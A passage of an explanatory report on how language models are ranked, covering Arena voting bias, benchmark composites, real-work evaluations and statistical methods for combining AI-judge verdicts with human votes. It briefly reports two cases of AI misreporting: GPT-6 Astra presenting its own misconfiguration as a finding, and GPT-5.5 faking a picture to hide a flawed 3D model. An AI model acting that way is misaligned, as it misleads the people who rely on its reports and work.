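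Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer can gain more by choosing among them. Two candidate versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059. For larger numbers of variants, the paper relies on simulation. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants but about 50 from twenty, which is hard to reconcile because trying more variants can't lower the expected maximum. The first result would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27. The smaller figure is easier to believe for versions of one model.

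LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes come in. This is correct for the part of the bias due to luck. If a variant is selected on the basis of 2,000 votes, the inflation in its combined rating falls to half after 2,000 fresh votes and to a tenth after 18,000. LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It also said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants.

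Fresh votes don't remove the other part of the gain, which comes from choosing the variant that Arena's users really do prefer. This isn't a fault if votes stand for quality, because the developer has picked its best model. But if votes partly reward length and charm, the developer may have picked a variant for those traits instead. The organisers also pointed out that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that developers can still choose the variant with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

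The second complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that some developers get much more Arena data than others. Developers who host their own models receive the prompts that Arena users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for models from the smaller company Reka.

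To measure how much such data helps, the team trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Against a fixed opponent, that would be a gain of about 200 Arena points. An AI judge scored these contests, so the gain with real voters might be smaller. More importantly, the training brought only limited benefits on other tasks. A model can therefore become much better at the kind of prompt Arena users write without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

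### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known example is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, advertising a rating that put the model second on Arena. Meta had earned that rating with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when Arena added it.

The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and they changed their policy. They also published the contests, and their early analysis found that style and tone played an important part in the result.

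Voters may have enjoyed the chatty version more, so the episode doesn't prove they were wrong. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one voters had rated. If someone fitted a composite's weights that month by pairing the experimental version's rating with the public version's benchmark scores, the weights would have reflected a false link between mediocre scores and second place.

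### What a composite inherits from the votes

A model's rating can be written as R = q + s + e, where q is its quality in use, s is everything else that voters like, and e is noise. A regression that predicts R from benchmark scores fits q and s together, so its predictions include whatever part of s the scores can predict. For example, if models that follow formatting instructions well also write attractive answers, the regression will give extra weight to a test of instruction following because the test also predicts attractiveness.

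A composite leaves out the part of s that no benchmark predicts and, if there are enough models, much of the noise. It can therefore be a better guide to quality than the votes it is based on, but it can also be worse, and you can't tell which from its correlation with the votes.

Suppose that a composite correlates at 0.9 with votes, and that votes correlate at 0.7 with usefulness at work. It's tempting to multiply these and conclude that the composite correlates at 0.63 with usefulness. But the true figure can lie anywhere in the range

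0.9 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.7²))

which runs from 0.32 to 0.94. Only a direct comparison with usefulness can narrow it down.

Using style-controlled ratings as the target would remove some of s, but also whatever quality goes with longer answers. The composite would still reflect Arena's mix of topics, and it would still depend on old ratings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had all but stopped appearing in contests, most of them without announcement. The ratings of those models reflect what users asked at the time, but a regression treats them as equivalent to ratings from this month.

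### When developers optimise the composite

A developer who calculates a composite score for every version of a model will naturally keep the highest-scoring versions, which makes the score less reliable.

If the composite correlates at 0.4 with user preference among 20 versions of one model, the version with the highest composite will be about 1.87 standard deviations above average on the composite, but only 0.4 × 1.87, or 0.75, standard deviations above average in preference. Choosing that version still helps the developer, but less than half as much as its composite score suggests. A correlation of 0.4 may be optimistic, since *RSI Arena* found no positive relation among its retrained assistants.

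Training a model to raise its composite score is riskier than using the score to choose among finished versions. The weights describe how benchmark scores and user ratings were related in models that nobody had trained to raise the composite. A developer who wants a higher composite will look for the easiest way to get one, such as training the model on the format of a heavily weighted test, and scores on that test may then no longer relate to user preference as they did before.

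Negative weights let a developer raise a model's predicted rating by making the model worse. The exact fit to three models gave knowledge a weight of −5, so a 10-point drop in knowledge would raise a model's predicted rating by 50 points. BenchAlign's negative weights on single questions would similarly reward wrong answers. Negative weights may be harmless in a forecast of how existing models rank, but a score that uses them is a poor target for training. Equal weights never reward a model for getting worse, though a developer can still concentrate on whichever subtasks are easiest to improve.

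### Models at work

Some evaluations test models on real work instead of using fixed exam questions or crowdsourced votes. Epoch AI, for example, gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Its researchers graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

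*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the output of every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. A voter glancing at the work would probably have noticed the cluttered chart but might have missed the experimental error.

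The second round, in November, shows that a benchmark index may reveal little about such work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where they were nearly tied. On the staff tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In October, GPT-6 Astra had been ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it at work.

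A gap of 17 points is large, but the tests contain few tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful, but it lowers the average score and makes progress over time harder to track. The tasks also cover only research at one institute, which is a narrow sample of the work people do.

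The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, including architecture, animation and web applications. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

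These differences are much larger than those on the other scales. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were a point apart on the Artificial Analysis index in June. Fable 5 led Arena's text board in early September, but was only 15 points ahead of tenth place. Voters comparing two answers to an everyday question may see hardly any difference between the models, even if one can finish twice as many demanding projects as the other. Newer models aren't always better at this work. The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, less than much older systems.

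Static benchmarks have the same problem in medicine. Developers often cite high scores on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, as evidence of clinical ability. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa et al., 2025) compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps between what the tests measure and what clinical work requires. An exam question states the relevant facts and lists possible answers, but a doctor has to find out which facts are relevant. A hospital would learn little more from a composite score that gave MedQA a large weight because it happened to predict Arena votes.

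Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should test the validity of benchmarks rather than abandon them. Like psychologists validating their tests, researchers would use data to check whether a benchmark predicts performance on the task it is supposed to represent. They could check user votes the same way, by taking models with known results on staff tasks or freelance projects and testing whether arena ratings predict those results better than static benchmarks do.

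### Arena's own move towards completed tasks

Arena's 2026 leaderboard for agents, which measures whether long tasks get done, is a step in the same direction.

Agents are harder to rank than chatbots because the result depends on both the model and the tools and software around it. Arena's organisers worked on this problem in an earlier project, Agent Arena. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model so that each side's strength is the sum of the strengths of its parts. Suppose one agent combines a model of strength 0.5 with a tool of strength 0.3, and its opponent combines a model of strength 0.6 with a tool of strength 0.1. The first agent should win 52% of the time, even though its model is weaker. A leaderboard that attributed the whole result to the model would therefore rank the weaker model higher.

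Some of the objections to votes don't apply to measures of completed tasks. Good formatting can't make a program run, and errors have more time to appear in a session with many steps. But measuring completed tasks doesn't change who uses Arena or what they choose to work on. Precision is also still a problem. Improvado, a marketing-data company that compared Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Fable was first on the agent leaderboard but that the error bars overlapped.

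Users can also judge whether a task is complete by how the result looks. The Decoder reports that in one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 produced a flawed 3D model of a building and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. The evaluators could compare the result with a professional's work, but an ordinary user would have had only the picture and the model file, and might well have counted the task as done.

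## Using benchmark scores and votes in one estimate

So far, this report has used benchmark scores to predict votes. But a developer who has just released a model often has both benchmark scores and a few hundred votes, and can use them together to estimate the rating that the model would settle at after many more votes.

### Weighting each estimate by its precision

The simplest way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. If benchmarks predict a rating p with error e_p, and the votes so far give v with error e_v, then

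combined rating = (p/e_p² + v/e_v²) / (1/e_p² + 1/e_v²)

combined error = 1 / √(1/e_p² + 1/e_v²)

Suppose the benchmarks predict a rating of 1460 with an error of 40, and early votes give 1490 with an error of 20. The votes have half the error, so they get four times the weight. The combined rating is 0.2 × 1460 + 0.8 × 1490 = 1484, with an error of about 18.

We can also express the value of the prediction in votes. Against evenly matched opponents with reliable ratings, n votes give a rating with a standard error of about 347/√n points, so an error of 20 points corresponds to about 300 votes and an error of 40 to about 75. The prediction, with an error of 40, counts as much as about 75 votes however many the model already has, so its influence soon fades as votes accumulate.

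| Votes on the new model | Error from votes alone | Weight on the prediction | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40 | 50% | 28 |
| 300 | 20 | 20% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 7% | 10.6 |
| 5,000 | 4.9 | 1.5% | 4.9 |

The error may be larger than 40 points. The regression by Fradkin and colleagues left about 52 points unexplained, which would make each of its predictions as informative as about 45 votes.

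### Understated and shared errors

The formula works only if the prediction's error is measured on held-out models. Suppose a developer measured the 40-point error on the models used for fitting, and the error on new models is 80. The prediction still gets a fifth of the weight and the calculated error is still 18, but the true error of the combined estimate is √(0.2² × 80² + 0.8² × 20²), or about 23, which is worse than the 20 points from votes alone. In this example, adding the prediction makes the estimate less accurate whenever the prediction's true error is above 60.

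The two errors must also be independent. Suppose that people who try a model in its first week mostly ask for code, and that the composite relies heavily on coding benchmarks. Both measures will then overestimate the eventual rating of a model that is unusually good at code. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate has an error of 21, again worse than the votes alone, and the best weight for the prediction is zero.

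A bias that affects both estimates equally is harder to correct, because no choice of weights removes it. If both estimates are 15 points too high, every weighted average of them is also 15 points too high.

Whether something counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If voters favor long answers, that preference is part of the arena rating, so it isn't an error in a forecast of the rating, but it is an error in an estimate of usefulness at work. A composite with weights fitted to votes may share this error. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 30 points, the error in estimating usefulness is 36 points from votes alone and 35 from votes and the composite combined, while the formula gives 18.

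### Polyrating

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, combine the evidence earlier, while estimating the ratings. Their system fits votes from several tasks and judges at the same time. A model's rating in a particular contest is

rating = base + Σ αⱼfⱼ + Σ βⱼhⱼ

The base is the model's general rating. The values fⱼ describe features of the answer, such as its length. Their coefficients αⱼ are the same for every model, so they measure a judge's biases. The values hⱼ indicate the task. For example, one of them is 1 for a coding question and 0 otherwise. Each model has its own coefficients βⱼ for these values, so a model's rating for code is its base plus its β for code.

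The program minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of α²/(2σ²) or β²/(2σ²) for each coefficient. The penalty builds precision weighting into the fit. If a model has no votes on its Chinese answers, the penalty keeps its β for Chinese at zero, so its predicted rating for Chinese equals its base rating. As votes accumulate, they outweigh the penalty. The constant σ serves as the error of the initial prediction, and Dekoninck and colleagues choose it by cross-validation for new tasks.

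The bias terms differ considerably between human and AI judges. The table gives each feature's average effect in rating points, estimated from Arena votes and from WildBench, which uses AI judges.

| Feature of the answer | Human voters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 41 | 48 |
| Position on the screen | 3 | 38 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |
| More positive in sentiment | 8 | 0 |
| More repetitive | −5 | 9 |
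| Easier to read | 11 | −4 |

Simply pooling the two kinds of vote would therefore mix two sets of biases into one rating.

A static benchmark can enter the same fit as a series of contests. A model wins a question if it answers correctly and its opponent doesn't, and two right or two wrong answers count as a tie. The expected win rate is then

½ × (1 + accuracy of A − accuracy of B)

The problem is that easy benchmarks compress the differences. Two models with accuracies of 95% and 90% get a win rate of 52.5%, which equals only 17 rating points, even if voters strongly prefer one of them. Dekoninck and colleagues add a parameter that stretches the benchmark's win rates, and choose its value by how well the resulting ratings predict the human votes in the training data. (Their printed formula multiplies the whole expression by this parameter, so two equally accurate models would no longer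 get 50%. Presumably they meant to multiply only the difference in accuracy.)

The researchers measured the saving at 10,000 human votes, compared with fitting those votes alone.

| Additional information | Votes to predict | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard, a static benchmark | All Arena tasks | 41% |
| WildBench, scored by an AI judge | All Arena tasks | 38% |
| Votes on other tasks | Hard prompts | 77% |
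| Votes on other tasks | Chinese prompts | 58% |
| Votes on other tasks | Coding prompts | 38% |
| Votes on Chinese and on coding | Chinese coding prompts | 25% |

The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages mean. It defines them as the extra votes the ordinary method needs, so 77% would mean 17,700 votes instead of 10,000. But it also describes 77% as a fourfold reduction in cost, which is right only if 77% is the share of votes saved, with the number needed falling from about 43,500 to 10,000. For MixEval-Hard, the ordinary method would need about 14,100 votes under the first interpretation and 16,900 under the second.

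Even the larger saving is modest for each model. The full data set has 129 models, and each vote involves two of them. If the votes were spread evenly, MixEval-Hard would replace between 64 and 107 votes per model, close to the 75 in the example above. The saving per model would be larger if fewer models took part. Either way, the saving matters for models with a hundred votes and hardly at all for those with thousands. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that their ratings and the ordinary ones converge as votes accumulate.

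Fitting tasks together also makes ratings comparable between tasks. To set its scale, Arena fixed one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 on every leaderboard. Because Mixtral is weak in Chinese, 97 of 114 models appeared to gain rating on Chinese prompts. In the joint fit, only 67 gained, and those that gained significantly all came from Chinese developers. The comparison is still relative, so if every model were bad at Chinese, the ratings would not show it.

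### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a general statistical method for combining a few measurements that are hard to collect with many that are easy to collect. In the studies of Arena data, the easily collected measurements are verdicts by an AI judge that reads both answers to a user's prompt, not static benchmark scores.

The method uses the human sample to measure the judge's bias. Let h be the share of contests that model A wins according to people in a small sample, j the share that it wins according to the judge in that same sample, and J the judge's share in a much larger set. The estimate is

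h + λ(J − j)

Suppose people give A 60% of 200 contests, and the judge gives it 68% of the same 200 and 70% of 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62%. The judge overrates A by 8 points, but this error cancels out in the difference between its two percentages. That 2-point difference is evidence that the 200 contests were slightly harder for A than usual, so it is added to the 60%.

The factor λ sets how much weight this evidence gets. With λ = 0.5 the estimate is 61%, and with λ = 0 the judge has no effect on it. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a program can choose the one with the smallest variance. In a large sample, a useless judge therefore adds almost no variance.

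Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply the same correction to Bradley-Terry ratings. They add λ times the judge's loss on the large set to the human loss, then subtract λ times the judge's loss on the contests that people also judged. They tested this on 16,000 Arena votes for 20 models, hiding most of the human votes and using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The corrected ratings were as precise as uncorrected ratings based on 20% to 25% more human votes. With other judges, the gain was 20% to 35%.

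That seems small for an almost unlimited supply of AI verdicts. The reason is that the gain depends on how well the judge predicts single votes. With the best λ and a very large number of AI verdicts, n human votes are worth about

n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdict and a person's on the same contest. A gain of 25% requires an r of 0.45. For wins and losses that are evenly split, this means that the judge and the voter agree 72% of the time.

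A newer judge doesn't necessarily agree with voters more often. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the judge on a public set of 55,000 Arena votes and found that it agreed with the voters 68.34% of the time. By the formula, adding its judgments is equivalent to collecting about 16% more votes. The paper also trains a classifier to predict which contests the judge and the voter will agree on. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses control variates, a closely related method, and suggests training the judge on existing human votes to raise its correlation with voters.

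A benchmark prediction helps more than an AI judge when a model has few votes, but less when it has many. A prediction with an error of 40 is worth 75 votes regardless of how many the model has. A judge that adds 25% to the vote count is worth 25 votes to a model with 100 and 1,250 to a model with 5,000, and it matches the prediction at 300.

The correction also assumes that the human sample represents the contests being evaluated. If a developer's own staff supply the human votes but the AI judge is used on customers' prompts, the bias measured on the staff sample may differ from the judge's bias on those prompts. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the error margins may then be invalid, and they give other formulas for cases where only the mix of inputs differs.

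### Ranks with honest margins

Developers often care more about a model's rank than its rating. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) use the same correction to calculate a range of possible ranks for each model. They estimate all the win rates with a joint margin of error, then check which pairs of models they can distinguish from the data. These pairs determine each model's best and worst possible ranks, like Arena's rank spread.

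One test of the method used 12 models from Arena. Each trial had 6,336 contests judged by an AI, and 990 of these also had a human vote. The ranks used for comparison came from human votes on all 6,336 contests. When GPT-4 was the only judge, the most frequent rank differed from the rank based on human votes for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After the correction, it differed for 3.

GPT-4's uncorrected ranks also had narrower ranges than the corrected ones, so they looked more certain even though they were wrong more often. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to 990 human votes gave a better balance of narrow ranges and agreement with the human ranking than the votes alone, but adding verdicts from GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, did not.

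### New models without any votes

Both methods need some human votes on every model. Two papers from 2026 estimate the rating of a model without any, from AI verdicts on its answers and from past human votes on other models.

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested eight AI judges on 55 models from Arena. The judges ranked the models well, with Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. All eight exaggerated the differences between models, tending to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low.

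Kargi and Salinas traced much of this to the way in which the usual method records a win. Their judges score both answers, and an 8 against a 2 counts the same as a 9 against an 8. They replaced the win or loss with a probability that increases with the difference in scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here s is the score difference and β is a constant estimated from data. This reduced the average error on held-out models to 17.9 points. If the errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 22 points, so the estimate is about as precise as one based on 240 human votes.

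The paper also gives a way to set the rating's error margin. Resampling the AI verdicts shows how much the rating varies by chance, but it can't reveal a bias that every verdict shares. Kargi and Salinas therefore take models with known human ratings, divide each model's actual error by its resampling error, and sort the resulting ratios. With 54 such models and a target of 90%, they multiply the new model's resampling error by the 50th smallest ratio to get the margin. The resulting interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the new model's human rating if that model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a model much stronger than all of them.

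Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, model the judges' behaviour in more detail. For each judge, they estimate a sensitivity c and a bias h that depends on features of the two answers:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c(a − b) + h))

The strengths a and b are the ones human votes would produce. A judge with c = 2 doubles every difference in strength, so the method halves the judge's differences. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 20 Arena models, leaving out the human votes on one model at a time. The estimated rank differed from the human rank by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for a version of prediction-powered ranking adapted to the task. The typical rating error was equivalent to 32 Arena points, compared with 50 for pooling human and AI verdicts.

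However, the stated 95% intervals were too narrow, and contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. Noise in the human scores could explain some of the misses. The intervals' average width implies a standard error of about 16 points, half the actual error, so a developer who used 16 in the precision formula would give the estimate about four times too much weight.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that only human votes can establish how far apart models are on the human scale. If past votes leave that scale uncertain by 5%, the estimated score of a model 200 points above average has an error of at least 10 points, however many AI verdicts a developer buys. Deciding whether two models are equally strong doesn't depend on the scale, so more AI verdicts continue to help with that.

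### Ratings for a single prompt

Except for Polyrating's task ratings, the estimates above give each model one number. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, by Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), instead predicts a rating for each model on any prompt. It is an alternative to a composite that uses the same weights for every prompt, since the right balance between coding and writing depends on what a user asks.

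Prompt-to-Leaderboard takes a small language model and replaces the layer that produces text with one that outputs a Bradley-Terry strength for each of 130 models. The modified model reads only the prompt, not the answers, and was trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The overall leaderboard predicted 41,507 held-out votes better than a coin toss, and the largest version of the modified model improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

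The predicted ratings vary a lot between topics. OpenAI's o1-mini has a predicted win rate against GPT-4o of 68.8% on arithmetic, which corresponds to a lead of 137 rating points, and 46.9% on suspenseful horror stories, which corresponds to a deficit of 22 points.

Such differences are hard to measure by counting votes within a category. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts involve SQL, a database language, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would require 500,000 to 830,000 votes overall. A company could instead run the program on a few hundred of its own prompts and average the predicted win rates. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes.

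Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. On Arena in January 2025, the best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest model it could choose. The largest version of the router also scored higher than every model in a small pool on LiveBench, whose questions have checkable answers. Votes therefore contain some information about which model will answer a particular question correctly.

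One variant uses the "both are bad" votes, which ordinary ratings treat as ties. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, so that

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Two models with a strength of 1 would both fail 16% of the time, and two with a strength of 3 would both fail only 2% of the time. This gives the strengths an absolute meaning that ratings from wins and losses lack.

The method can't rate models that were absent from its training votes, and those are the models for which a benchmark composite is most useful. Its ratings also reflect whatever voters reward, including style. Per-prompt ratings could still be a better target for fitting a composite's weights, because a company could use the ratings predicted for its own prompts.

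### An arena rating as one component of an index

A simpler approach is to treat the arena rating as one more benchmark and include it in a weighted average. This requires converting the rating to the same scale as the other scores, and the choice of conversion can affect the result more than the weight does.

The effect of a rating on a combined index depends on how the rating is scaled as well as on its weight. Suppose the rating gets 20% of an index that runs from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis scales its own Elo ratings so that 2,000 points span the whole range. With that formula, the 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena's November text board would change the index by 0.26 points. If the tenth model's rating were instead scaled to 0 and the first model's to 100, the same gap would change the index by 20 points.

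An index total also differs in meaning from a precision-weighted estimate. In the earlier example, 1484 is a forecast of one quantity, with an error margin that later votes can test. The benchmark prediction gets less weight as votes accumulate because the votes become more reliable. In an index, the arena rating keeps its 20% weight whether it rests on 300 votes or 80,000. The total reflects a judgment about how much popularity should count relative to test scores. A buyer who shares that judgment can use the index, but the total doesn't estimate any rating or success rate.

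Such an index also agrees with Arena partly because it includes the arena rating. Suppose a benchmark average and the arena rating correlate at 0.4 among leading models, and both have the same spread. An index that gives the benchmark average 80% of the weight and the arena rating 20% would correlate at 0.58 with the rating, although the benchmarks predict votes no better than before. To test how well the benchmarks predict votes, a developer would have to remove the arena rating from the index.
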